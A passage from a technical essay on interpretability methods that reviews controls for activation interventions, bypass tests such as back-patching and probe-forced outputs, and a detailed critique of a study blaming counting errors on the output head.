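| Random, drawn to match the spread of natural states | −0.0010 to −0.0003 | about 1.9 |
| Fitted to scrambled cue labels | 0.0017 to 0.0022 | 0.83 to 1.04 |

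The result failed because the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and the plan required that share to be reliably below 50%. The cue direction beat the random direction with all three seeds, so with only the random direction for comparison, the result would have looked like a small but clear success.

It failed even though the cue direction's effect was reliably larger than the scrambled direction's with two of the three seeds. The scrambled direction may also be too strict a control. Eftekharizadeh notes that scrambling changes which pairs of options appear in the fit. The procedure also still combines real differences between cued states, only under the wrong labels, so erasing this direction may remove some information about the cue. The comparison shows that a random direction is not a sufficient control, but it does not show that 61% to 76% of the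 effect was unrelated to the cue.

### The one result that passed

Eftekharizadeh later ran the same test on a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. The cue changed this model's answers much less often, raising the rate of the wrong option by 29.7 points. It was just as easy to read, with an R² of 0.94. Erasing the direction had no clear effect. Replacing its value had an effect of 0.00047, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16% to 23% of that effect. The results met every condition in the plan with all three seeds.

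However, replacement changed the state nearly three times as much along the cue direction as along the scrambled one, and about twelve times as much as along the random one. If effects are proportional to edit size, edits of equal size would put the scrambled direction's share at roughly 40% to 65%, which is no longer clearly below the limit.

The design also changes which option the cue names and whether the cue agrees with the answer at the same time. The model always has to explain answer X, so a cue that names X agrees with the answer and a cue that names another option contradicts it. The explanation could change because of the contradiction, regardless of which option the cue names. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both problems and leaves the criterion unchanged. A replication would need edits of equal size and a way to change the option without changing whether the cue agrees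 with the answer.

### Working rules

Researchers should choose the site of an intervention before they see the results it will be judged on, just as they should with a probe's layer. Eftekharizadeh chose each model's layer by how well the cue could be predicted on a separate set of development questions. This method selected layers 2 and 3, where the hidden states are still close to the words of the prompt. The cue may be easiest to read there but have its effect at other layers.

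Researchers should also measure how much each intervention changes the hidden state. Erasing two directions of the same length can change it by different amounts, because erasing a direction removes whatever the state has along it. In the earlier example, erasing (0.6, 0.8) from the state (3, 1) removed 2.6, but erasing (0.8, −0.6) would remove only 1.8. Unequal edits can distort the comparison either way. In Qwen3-8B, erasing the control directions changed the state 1.5 to 3.5 times as much as erasing the cue direction, which could make the controls look too powerful.

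The final test questions should be used once, after every other choice is fixed. On an intermediate set of 58 questions, erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval that excluded zero, and neither control had a clear effect. On the test questions, the same measurement gave −0.0006, with an interval that included zero. Researchers would have reported a finding if they had stopped at the intermediate set, or if they had kept revising the method until the test questions gave a positive result.

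A failed control leaves the claim unestablished, but the model may still use the variable. The test may have targeted the wrong site or direction, or been too imprecise to detect the effect. For example, after the correction for alignment, the patching test on Qwen3-1.7B could not rule out a cue-specific effect about 2% as large as the effect of changing the cue. That is seven times the largest effect of erasing the cue direction in any of the four models.

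## Bypassing the suspected fault, and what recovery shows

The effects that survived Eftekharizadeh's controls were tiny. A bypass, which carries the answer around the suspected bottleneck instead of repairing it, can raise the weekday model from 20% to 95% in one step. Every bypass relies on some help that the model would not have in ordinary use, though people easily mistake gains this large for repairs. The table starts with the tests that rely on the most help.

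| Test | What it assumes | Result that would count against the bottleneck claim | Why it is not a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the true answer | Everything after the insertion point works | The model still answers wrongly | Someone must already know the answer |
| Force a probe's prediction into the logits | The probe works on new questions | None; a low score only shows that the probe is poor | It would put a weekday into every reply, whatever the question |
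| Retrain only the output rows for the permitted answers | A linear reader can separate the answers in the last hidden state | Well-trained rows stay near chance | The score depends on restricted outputs, and other sentences use the same rows |
| Move a hidden state to another layer | Earlier layers can process a later state | Control states recover as many answers | Researchers find the right layers by checking the answer |
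| Copy activations from a run that succeeded | The copied state carries what the failed run lacked | Unrelated states recover as many answers | It needs a successful run first |

Copying is hard to place in this order. If researchers choose the successful run because it has the right answer, they provide as much help as if they had inserted the answer directly.

### Inserting the true answer

Forcing the right token into the output gives 100% accuracy whatever is wrong with the model, so it checks only the code and the scoring rule. Inserting an intermediate answer is more useful. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model must work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. They describe earlier work that put the intermediate answer, Lennon,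 directly into the model's computation. If the model then answers "Yoko Ono", the second step works once it has the result of the first. If it still fails, a missing "Lennon" cannot be the whole explanation.

### Forcing a probe's prediction into the output

Suppose the weekday researchers read the day with their probe and push that day into the model's output. Accuracy rises from 20% to 95%, which looks like strong evidence that the model knew the day and could not say it. But the result follows from how they set up the test:

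1. The probe reads a hidden state and predicts a day.
2. The researchers add enough to that day's logit to put it above every other token.
3. With greedy decoding, the model outputs that day.
4. The output is therefore right exactly when the probe is right, so the two accuracies are equal.

None of these steps depends on what the model does after the layer the probe reads. The result would still be 95% if all the later layers were replaced with random weights, or if the probe were doing the calendar arithmetic itself from "Tuesday" and "45". The recovery confirms the probe's score but adds no evidence about why the model fails. In Garcia's counting study, forcing the output gave 98.7%, identical to the probe's score.

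If the prediction is added at a hidden state, the model's own layers have to carry it to the output, so the test can fail and is therefore informative. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to detect ten topics, such as yoga and chess, in four models. Every probe was 100% accurate on test data. Each probe's weights were then added to the hidden states to make the model write about the topic. This took much larger changes than steering with the logit lens, and strong changes made the text repetitive. In the three models that could follow instructions, asking for the topic gave a better balance between mentioning it and writing coherently. Forcing the word "yoga" into the logits would have worked every time, so it would not have revealed this weakness.

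### Retraining the output rows

Retraining the output rows can amount to training a linear probe, even though it looks more like a repair because it changes the model's own weights. Suppose researchers retrain only the seven weekday rows and let the model choose only among weekdays. The output head comes after the last hidden state, so the training leaves that state unchanged, and the seven rows act as a new linear classifier on it. Their accuracy is therefore another probe result, and it may not hold outside the restricted test. Garcia's retrained rows scored 60.7% when choosing among nine digits and 0% in free writing.

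Success doesn't show that the original rows were at fault, either. Suppose layer 30 consistently wrote "Monday" in place of "Friday", "Tuesday" in place of "Saturday", and so on. New output rows could learn this substitution and give the right day, even though the fault was in layer 30.

### What these tests do rule out

These tests do rule out the explanation that the model fails mostly because information is missing from the last hidden state. If retrained rows pick the right day for 90% of new questions, that state contains enough information to do so, in a form that a linear output head can read. A probe on the same state would have shown this too, but retraining the rows confirms it in the format the model itself uses.

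The evidence is stronger when researchers test rival sites equally and those fail. The weekday researchers could retrain the same number of weights in a middle layer, with the same examples and the same amount of tuning. If that gives 25% and retraining the output rows gives 90%, it is much less likely that any small amount of training would help. They should also retrain output rows for a task where they have good reason to think the model never computes the answer. If the rows do well there too, they are learning the task themselves.

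### Back-patching two-step questions

Biran and colleagues suspected that models often finish the first step too late. If "John Lennon" emerges only in a late layer, the layers that could have recalled his spouse may already have run. They tested this with back-patching. They recorded a hidden state at a later layer, then reran the same prompt with that state inserted at an earlier layer. This gives the state a second pass through some of the layers without adding information from outside the prompt and the model.

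In tests on six models, back-patching recovered 32% to 66% of the questions where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. The rate depended on the model and the token position. However, a question counted as recovered if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and identifying a successful one required comparing its output with the right answer.

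The same rule explains why accuracy stayed at 100% on questions the models had originally answered correctly. Each of these questions counted as correct if a single pair left its answer intact, so the result does not show that back-patching is harmless.

The other evidence for a late first step is mixed. Biran and colleagues also had the models describe their own hidden states in words, to see when the middle answer first appeared. On average, it appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones for four models, but earlier for the other two. Back-patching doesn't clearly locate the failure either, because applying it at the end of "Imagine" and at the last word of the prompt gave recovery rates within 10 points of each other in every model.

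Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because it works only for some layer pairs, which they cannot identify in advance. They expect that having the model write out its reasoning would be far more effective.

### Copying states from a run that succeeded

*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), a study of how audio models remember sounds over a conversation, pairs each failed run with a successful one from the same answer class and copies the successful run's hidden state at the last token into the failed run. Choosing the successful run requires knowing the right answer, which that run's hidden state may already contain. When the researchers inserted the states eight layers before the ones they came from, accuracy rose by at most 7 points. They conclude that recoverable information about the sounds is concentrated in the middle and upper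 layers. But the test changed only where the states were inserted, so the gain may have been small because early layers can't process states from later ones.

Copying hidden states from another run of the same question avoids choosing a donor by its answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM8K maths problems, which the model rarely solves without written reasoning. They copied one hidden state at a time from the written reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt. At least one copied state led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including nearly all of those the model had got wrong with written reasoning.

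Many of these states made the model start writing out its reasoning again, despite the instruction not to show its steps, rather than giving it a finished answer. After the patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer, which is not much better than the 8.7% it scored without any patch. Much of the recovery therefore shows that the model can solve these problems by writing out the steps, which was already clear from its accuracy with written reasoning.

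### Counting the tries

Both recovery rates also depend on how many tries each question gets. Suppose an intervention has 20 possible settings, and each has an independent 10% chance of producing the right answer to any question. All 20 fail with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. With 100 questions, the researchers would report very different results depending on how they chose the setting:

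| How researchers choose the setting | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
| One setting, fixed in advance | 10% |
| The best setting on one set of questions, scored on another | 10% |
| The best single setting, scored on the same 100 questions | about 16% |
| The best setting for each question | 88% |

If each of the 496 settings had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the correct answer, trying them all would recover 63% of questions by luck. Neighbouring layers tend to behave alike, so real tries are not independent and luck usually inflates recovery by less than this. But without a control that gets the same 496 tries, we can't tell how much of the recovery from back-patching is luck.

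In Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiments, patches that produced only a final answer were right 10.8% of the time, yet for 92.7% of problems at least one such patch was right. The best single combination of token position and layer, used for every problem, recovered 71% or 80%, depending on how much the model could write afterwards. The 71% and 80% figures are better evidence that the copied states have a real effect, although that effect may be to restart the written reasoning.

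Mehrafarin and colleagues did not give their random control the same chances as the real patches. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced the copied states with random vectors of the same length. The answer was still right in 20.7% of cases, an average of about 135 successes per problem. If one success per problem were enough, as it was for the real patches, random vectors might have recovered most of these problems too. They left out the places where the real patch had failed because chance successes there would inflate the control's score, but the control should count those successes.

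The remedy is to choose the setting on separate data, as with a probe's layer, and to give a random control the same number of tries. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* shows how much using separate data can matter. The paper tried to correct wrong counts by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5. In a first test on eight wrong answers from Qwen2.5-32B, the best layer fixed six, and a similar test on Gemma 2 27B suggested a rate of about 69%. The paper then used all the relevant failures, 102 for Qwen and 112 for Gemma, choosing the best of 16 layers on a random half and scoring it on the other half. Averaged over 20 such splits, the rates fell to 20% for Qwen and 5.5% for Gemma. Part of Qwen's drop may be because its first eight cases were near misses, which were probably easier to fix.

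*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) later applied back-patching to models that answer questions about images, choosing one setting for each model and task rather than one for each question. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points. The same search over layers on text versions of the tasks, which were expected to benefit less, produced smaller gains in roughly 79% of cases. However, the paper apparently chose the best settings on the same questions it used to report the gains. In a 32-layer model, the search would cover up to 765 settings, so the smallest reported gain, 0.3 points, could easily be luck.

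The same distinction arises when a model produces several answers and one must be chosen. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, had a model write five programs for each problem in a coding benchmark. The first program was correct 72.33% of the time, and at least one of the five was correct 84.07% of the time. Hu calls the 11.74-point difference the oracle gap. It is the most that any selection method could gain over always taking the first program. The selection methods Hu tested gained between 1.97 and 8.14 points. The best one ran the tests published with each problem, which Hu considers a partial oracle. The highest gain among the others was 3.50 points.

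Unlike an oracle, real selection methods also replace some right answers with wrong ones. On a set of difficult science questions, where the oracle gap was only 3.03 points, Hu had a model from the same family choose among the five answers. The model corrected 5 wrong answers but replaced 15 right ones with wrong ones.

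## A worked case: models that encode a count and do not state it

Garcia's May 2026 study of counting contains a probe, two bypasses and a proposed fix for the same model. It makes three claims. The geometric claim is that the model stores the count in a direction its output head cannot read. The diagnostic claim is that retraining nine rows of the output head shows that the fault lies in those rows. The deployable claim is that a small change to the attention layers makes the model count correctly in ordinary use. The study reports enough experiments for readers to check each claim against its other figures.

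### The task and the main results

In a simple example from Garcia's account of the work, a passage mentions three cats near a pond, then two dogs, then three more cats, and the model has to give the number of cats. The prompts differ in the count, the number of distracting animals, the length of the passage and the spacing of the animals. In the main tests, the counts run from 1 to 9 so that every answer is a single token, and most scores are averages of three runs of 200 prompts. Garcia did most of the work on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and repeated parts of it on Mistral-7B, Qwen3-14B and two small Pythia models.

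The evaluation uses three protocols. In the first, the answer is whichever of the nine digit tokens has the highest logit, so guessing scores 11%. In the second, the answer is the token with the highest logit in the full vocabulary of about 152,000. In the third, the model generates text with greedy decoding, usually up to eight tokens, and the first whole number counts as its answer.

| Qwen3-8B, entity counting | Among nine digits | Among all tokens | Free writing |
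|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Probe's prediction, rounded | 98.7% | – | 96.0% |
| Probe's prediction pushed into the logits | 98.7% | – | 72.4% |
| Nine retrained output rows | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| LoRA on query and value weights | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The probe is a linear regression that predicts a single number from the last token's hidden state at layer 2. The nine retrained rows belong to the digit tokens and contain 9 × 4,096 = 36,864 weights.

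LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to retrain a model. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices. In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from an AI company, the new matrix is:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and training adjusts only A and B. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the matrix that produces queries has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million. Garcia used rank 16, so B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, and together they have 131,072 entries.

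Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares a position's query with the keys of earlier positions to set how much weight each one gets, then adds up their values in those proportions. Changing the query and value weights in all 36 layers meant training 7.67 million parameters for 200 steps.

Garcia treats the probe's score as an upper bound on what repairing the output head could achieve. Garcia calls the nine-row repair "diagnostic" because it works when the model can output only the digits but fails when the model writes freely. Only the LoRA change counts as deployable, because it lets the model write the right number without a probe alongside it or any restriction on its output.

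### One repair, scored at 0% and at 99.9%

The table's free-writing column combines results from different tests. The probe's 96.0% and 72.4% come from plain prompts with up to 15 tokens of output, on which the unmodified model scored 0.1%, not 7.2%. On two other versions of the test, the unmodified model scored 25.5% and 38.8%. LoRA's 83.1% is the average of five runs on a mixture of entity counting, letter counting and addition. On entity counting alone, three runs scored 97.0%, 96.5% and 94.5%. Garcia warns readers not to compare free-writing scores across these versions.

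The 72.4% also depends on how much Garcia added to the logit of the digit the probe had predicted. The amount was 100 in the digits-only test but at most 20 in free writing, where adding 10 gave only 4.4%. Adding enough to put that digit above every other token should match the probe's 96.0%, so it is unclear what the 72.4% is an upper bound on.

A gentler push, which also raised neighbouring digits slightly, scored 13.2% in the digits-only column. Garcia attributes this to tokens such as spaces and newlines still scoring higher than the digits. Those tokens cannot be chosen when only digits are compared, so either the protocol label or the explanation is wrong.

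The nine-row repair varies even more from one test to another.

| Prompts and scoring | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main prompts, among nine digits | 13.7% | 60.7% |
| Main prompts, among all tokens, with rows trained to beat the other tokens | 0.0% | 60.3% |
| Separate runs, among all tokens, with rows not trained to do so | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same rows, free writing | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Free writing restricted to digits | 14.2% | 59.2% |
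| An older set of prompts, among nine digits | 11.3% | 93.8% |
| Chat format, first token, with rows trained in that format | 20.4% | 99.9% |
| Chat format, with rows trained on the synthetic prompts | 91% | 45.6% |

The 60.3% and the 0.0% in the main results almost certainly come from differently trained rows. If the right digit has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary for 60.3% of prompts, greedy decoding should begin with the right digit on those prompts, and those answers would be wrong only if the model then added a second digit. In the one experiment that reports both measures for the same rows, both were 0.0%.

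Garcia attributes the failure in free writing to the new hidden state that the output head receives at each step. On this account, the repaired rows cannot handle these states unless an earlier part of the model strengthens the count. But the first step uses the same hidden state as the next-token test, and the answer is only one token long. A simpler explanation is that the failing rows never learned to score higher than ordinary words. Garcia reports no free-writing score for the rows that did learn this.

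The label "diagnostic" may therefore reflect how Garcia trained the rows more than where they are in the model. In *The Unembedding Bottleneck* (2026), Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues make the same geometric claim about six models but repair the output matrix itself. They report that a LoRA correction to that matrix restored single-digit counting accuracy by up to 80% while preserving general abilities. Better-trained rows in Garcia's study might do the same, or they might make the model insert digits into ordinary sentences.

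### Can the output head read the count?

The geometric claim depends on the cosine of the angle between a probe's weight vector and each row of the output head. The cosine is 1 if the two directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. Garcia compared the count probe at each layer with the rows for number tokens and found cosines of at most 0.032.

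High dimensions don't force the cosine to be this small. A probe for the token the model was about to output had a cosine of 0.115. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the model scored 70.2%, the cosines between a probe for the answer and the rows for A to D were 0.31 to 0.48. Garcia suggests that digits in training text appear mostly in dates, lists and similar places, so training rarely pushes their rows towards the count direction. In support of this, training the nine rows on sums left the cosine almost unchanged, while training them on counting nearly quadrupled it.

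The cosine was also small in the other models, and it stayed at or below 0.026 in four prompt formats. At the late layers, Garcia tried four ways of finding the count direction. Two gave cosines of 0.011 and 0.016, close to the random level. The other two, the difference between class averages and the main axis of variation, gave 0.038 and 0.040, about three times the random level and above the study's own limit of 0.032. Still, all four cosines are small, and the measurement looks sound.

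A small cosine between the probe's weights and the output head's may not stop the head from reading the count. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. The first is the count plus a small disturbance n, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the second is n alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the disturbance and recovers the count exactly. A readout with weights (1, 1) gives the count plus 2n, which is never off by more than 0.2 and so always rounds to the right number. Both recover the count, even though the cosine between their weights is 0.

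A probe's weights show one good way to read a property, but they depend on what the probe has to cancel out as well as on where the property is. The class averages are a better guide to how the hidden state moves as the count rises, and they gave one of the two higher cosines. It would also be more informative to compare the count direction with the differences between digit rows, because whatever the rows share raises all nine logits together and does not affect which digit has the highest logit. The rows resemble one another closely, with an average cosine of 0.735 in Qwen3-8B, and *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* reports 0.865 for the rows of "1" and "2" in another Qwen model.

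In some of Garcia's other results, the model answers well even though the cosine is tiny. Training the nine rows on counting raised accuracy from 24.5% to 51.5%, but their cosine with the count direction rose only from 0.007 to 0.028, which is still in the range that is supposed to make the count unreadable.

The natural-language prompts are a bigger problem for the claim. Garcia wrote 540 of them about dogs, flowers, tools and other things, in forms such as stories, recipes and news items. In chat format, with up to 15 tokens to answer, the unmodified model got 88.7% right. The cosine was 0.015, as small as on the synthetic prompts. Pushing the probe's prediction into the logits raised accuracy to 97.6%, so there was still a gap, but only of about nine points.

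Garcia concludes from this test that the bottleneck is "a property of the weight matrix, not the task distribution". The result suggests the opposite, because the weight matrix was the same in both tests and produced the right digit nearly nine times in ten in one of them. Garcia also argues that the chat format lets the model get around the misalignment by writing several tokens. This may be true, but when the right digit appears, its logit still comes from the same row of the output head, so the row can evidently read the count from some hidden states.

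The study also interprets cosines inconsistently. Garcia calls the probe directions for natural and synthetic prompts nearly orthogonal because their cosine is 0.114, but uses the cosine of 0.115 for the model's next token as the example of good alignment.

Other explanations also fit the main facts. A late layer might raise a wrong digit's score without erasing the count, as Venkatesh proposed for repeated words. Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can* (2026), studied two models of about 30 billion parameters and could also recover the count when the answer was wrong. They found that the average hidden states for neighbouring high counts are three to six times closer together than those for low counts. A readout could therefore point in the right direction and still confuse 8 with 9. The small cosine in Garcia's study is real, but the evidence that it causes the miscounting is weak.

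### What the nine rows locate

The diagnostic claim requires only that new digit rows read a count that the original rows miss, so it does not depend on the cosines. The rise in accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% supports the claim, and the rise from 20.4% to 99.9% in chat format supports it more strongly. Accuracy also rose in other models, though unevenly: from 26.2% to 92.0% in Mistral-7B, from 11.0% to 58.2% in Qwen3-14B and from about 10% to 31.4% in Pythia-410M.

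Several of Garcia's controls were almost certain to pass. One shuffled the trained rows among the digits, so that the row for "3" might score "7". Shuffling the labels of any good classifier reduces its accuracy to about chance. Another put the trained rows at random non-digit tokens, and accuracy matched the unmodified model's exactly, at 17.0%. The original digit rows stayed in place, so the choice among digits could not change. A third replaced the probe's weights with a random direction before pushing its prediction into the logits, and accuracy stayed at 11.3%. This confirms that the probe's weights matter, but they would matter just as much if the probe itself were doing the counting.

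The tests on other tasks are more useful. On GSM8K, probes could not recover the answer before the model had worked through the problem (R² was close to zero), and retraining the digit rows raised accuracy only from 9.6% to 12.8%. If the new rows could learn any task from a few hundred examples, accuracy should have risen more. This makes it more likely that, on the counting prompts, the rows read out a count that earlier layers had computed.

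MMLU was a second negative control. Retraining the rows for the four answer letters lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 55.6%. Garcia takes this as a sign that MMLU has no bottleneck, which is reasonable given the large cosines. But retraining could have kept the original rows, so the drop of nearly 15 points also shows that the method can do much worse than the best available rows. The 60.7% on counting may likewise be well below what the best rows would achieve.

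Letter counting casts further doubt on the study's idea of an upper bound. The repaired rows scored 98.0% there, and the probe that was supposed to limit them scored 96.8%. With 600 prompts, luck could explain a difference of 1.2 points. There is also a structural reason why the probe does not limit the rows, because nine rows can do everything that rounding a probe's prediction can. If the prediction is ĉ, the nearest digit k is the one that minimises:

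(ĉ − k)² = ĉ² − 2kĉ + k²

The first term is the same for every digit, so rounding picks the digit with the highest kĉ − k²/2. Each of these nine scores is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant. Nine rows can therefore copy the rounding probe if something in the hidden state supplies the constants. They can also learn rules that rounding a single number cannot express.

The probe also reads a different hidden state (layer 2) from the output rows, which read the end of the last layer. In *RepProbe*, whose main probe reads the same state as the output head, the choice of layer made little difference. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average error was 2.97 repetitions with a probe at layer 18 and 3.05 with one at the last layer.

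In Garcia's study the choice seems to matter more. The probe's R² is 0.993 at layer 2 and 0.974 at the last layer. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 9 and errors are normally distributed, rounding the probe's output would give the right digit about 98% of the time at layer 2 and 77% at the last layer. The first estimate is close to the scores that Garcia measured at layer 2. If the second is also about right, a rounding probe at the site the rows read would score about 16 points higher than the rows, not 38 points higher as in the main table.

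A different kind of probe did much better at the last layer. In an appendix, Garcia reports that a nine-way classifier trained on final-layer states got 100% of test questions right. Nine output rows have the same form as this classifier, so they should be able to come close to 100% on the same prompts. The prompts may have differed, though, because the appendix doesn't name the protocol and the unmodified output head scored 10% there instead of 13.7%. The same kind of classifier got only 47.8% at layer 2, where simple rounding gets over 95%. Either the prompts or positions differed, or this kind of classifier can miss half the available answers when it has too little data or fits poorly.

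Garcia instead attributes the 60.7% to a ceiling set by the task. To test this, Garcia retrained the rows by gradient descent, which raised the score from 56.7% to 67.5%, and then retrained 50 more rows, which left it at exactly 67.5%. If scoring was restricted to digits, as described in the protocol, the extra rows could not have changed the score, because they belong to tokens that cannot be chosen. Garcia's proposed reason for the ceiling, that digits lose to the other 150,000 tokens, would also fail under this restriction, because digits would compete only with each other.

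The repaired rows were right for 92% to 100% of prompts when the answer was 1 or 2, 31% when it was 7 and 72% when it was 9. This pattern does not fit competition from other tokens, which should make 9 the hardest answer, because the right digit ranked 93rd in the unmodified model's vocabulary when the answer was 9 and 9th when it was 1. One plausible cause is the fitting method. Least-squares regression, which Garcia used in at least some versions of the repair, tends to neglect the middle categories when the categories lie along a line.

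We are fairly confident that Qwen3-8B's final hidden state contains much more information about the count than its digit rows extract on these prompts. But the fault may have arisen earlier, as in the weekday example. The chat results suggest that the hidden states are part of the problem, because rows trained on the synthetic prompts cut accuracy in chat format from 91% to 45.6%.

### The LoRA change and the reason given for it

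The LoRA change is the clearest practical success in the study. It raised accuracy on entity counting to about 96% without a probe or any restrictions on the output. On mixed tasks, accuracy averaged 83.1% over five runs but varied widely, from 71.5% to 89.0%.

Garcia says the change works by rerouting the count to where the output head can read it. The main evidence is that the right digit's median rank in the vocabulary went from 55,980 to 1 under the logit lens at the last layer. The starting rank is suspicious because the lens at that layer should give nearly the same ranking as the model's actual output, where the right digit's reported rank was between 9 and 93. Unless the prompts were very different, at least one of these measurements is wrong, and the improvement may be far smaller than it looks.

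Garcia also says that improving the rank causes higher accuracy, and that accuracy reaches at least 86.5% on tasks where the rank falls to between 1 and 16. But in letter counting, the rank fell to 16 and the model scored 51.2%.

A comparison of places to apply LoRA gives a more direct test. Garcia ran it once, with a single random seed, on entity counting.

| Weights that LoRA changed | Accuracy in free writing | Lens rank of the right digit |
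|---|---|---|
| Keys | 49.5% | 1 |
| Queries and values | 63.5% | 9 |
| Queries | 67.0% | 14 |
| Values | 68.0% | 229 |
| Attention output | 87.0% | 22 |
| MLP | 96.0% | 3,384 |

In the accompanying post, Garcia says this experiment was meant to prove that queries and values were the only right target, but showed the opposite. Garcia then decided that the result strengthened the geometric argument. On this reading, the MLP version works through "general capacity", while the query and value version works by realigning the count with the output head, as its better lens rank shows.

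This reinterpretation came after the prediction had failed, and the table doesn't support it. The keys had the best lens rank and the lowest accuracy, while the MLP had the worst rank and the highest accuracy. Garcia writes that queries and values together have the best rank of any single-matrix version, but they are two matrices, and the keys alone had a better rank. Garcia also didn't measure general capacity separately, for instance by checking whether the MLP version improved on unrelated tasks.

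The MLP's lead could reflect a general advantage of applying LoRA to MLPs rather than anything specific to counting. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on attention alone did worse than LoRA on the MLPs in several kinds of training, even when both versions trained about the same number of weights. Adding attention to the MLP version didn't improve it further. In Garcia's comparison, the MLP version probably also had more trainable weights, because rank 16 trains about 3.7 times as many in Qwen3-8B's larger MLP matrices as in its query and value matrices.

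The comparison's baseline, which trains the queries and values, scored 63.5%, but Garcia's main runs on entity counting never scored below 94.5% with the same two sets of weights. The comparison may have changed only one layer per run. Garcia reports 0.13 million trained weights for the queries, which matches the 131,072 needed for one layer, while all 36 layers would need 4.7 million. If each run did change only one layer, we can learn little from the comparison about the version in the main results. The 0.13 million figure may also be a misprint.

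To call the change deployable, Garcia would also need to show whether it harms the model in other ways. Garcia reports no test of the LoRA model beyond its three training tasks, despite having MMLU and GSM8K set up for other experiments. The row repair did serious damage when Garcia moved it from synthetic prompts to chat format, and Garcia doesn't report checking whether LoRA does the same.

Garcia also did not compare LoRA with a good prompt. Garcia reports that prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning scored at most 12.0%, but this test looked only at the next token, so the model could not write out any steps. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asking three larger models to enumerate the items before answering raised their accuracy to between 97% and 100%. That task was different, counting the items in a bracketed list, but the instruction would be easy to try here.

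LoRA clearly makes Qwen3-8B much better at counting in free writing on prompts like those it was trained on. Garcia's evidence does not show that the query and value weights are the right ones to change, or that the changed model is fit to replace the original.

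## From diagnosis to remedy: how often the one yields the other

Garcia blamed the output head for the counting errors, but of the places where Garcia tried LoRA, the MLPs gave the best result. Researchers who edit facts in language models had already run into a similar mismatch. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the layer that holds a fact is usually not the best one to edit.

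### Tracing facts and editing them

Causal tracing is a version of activation patching used to find where a model holds a fact. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then rerun the noisy prompt with the original MLP outputs restored in a few neighbouring layers at one token position. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, those outputs carry information about the fact. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns, so a recovery to 0.5 would give an effect of 0.54.

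ROME, a method for editing facts, edits a layer chosen using averaged tracing results. It makes a small, calculated change to one weight matrix in one MLP so that the model completes the prompt with a new answer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each one with a false answer, trying nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits at a layer should work best for the facts with the strongest tracing effects there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, weakly opposite to this prediction, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

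Tracing could explain little in that comparison, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. A broader and more convincing test added MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five. Besides inserting a false answer, the researchers erased the fact, strengthened it, made the model give the answer it had given to the noisy prompt, or trained it to give the right answer despite the noise. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most reliably when the task was to give the right answer despite the noise, which closely resembles tracing. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the trace.

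One possible reason is that layers add to the hidden state, so an edit at one layer can outweigh a fact stored at another. Suppose layer 16 adds 5 to the logit of "Seattle". Tracing would correctly pick out layer 16, but an edit to layer 6 that ends up adding 8 to the logit of "Rome" could still make the model answer "Rome", even though layer 16 still adds 5 to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation ("Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do") but leave it to others to test. They still see a use for tracing, which had helped to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME does work better at that position than at others.

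### When the storage site is known

Tracing might also have failed because it found the wrong layers. Two later studies on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model) avoided this problem because the researchers decided in advance which weights would store the information.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two models facts about invented authors while updating only a random 10% of the vectors that MLPs use to write to the hidden state. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or an equally large random set elsewhere. Across four unlearning methods and five random seeds, changing the vectors that had been updated did not detectably improve the trade-off between forgetting these facts and keeping others (every p-value was above 0.3). For one method, the average trade-off scores on Llama 3.1 8B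 were 0.619 for the updated vectors and 0.625 for the random set elsewhere.

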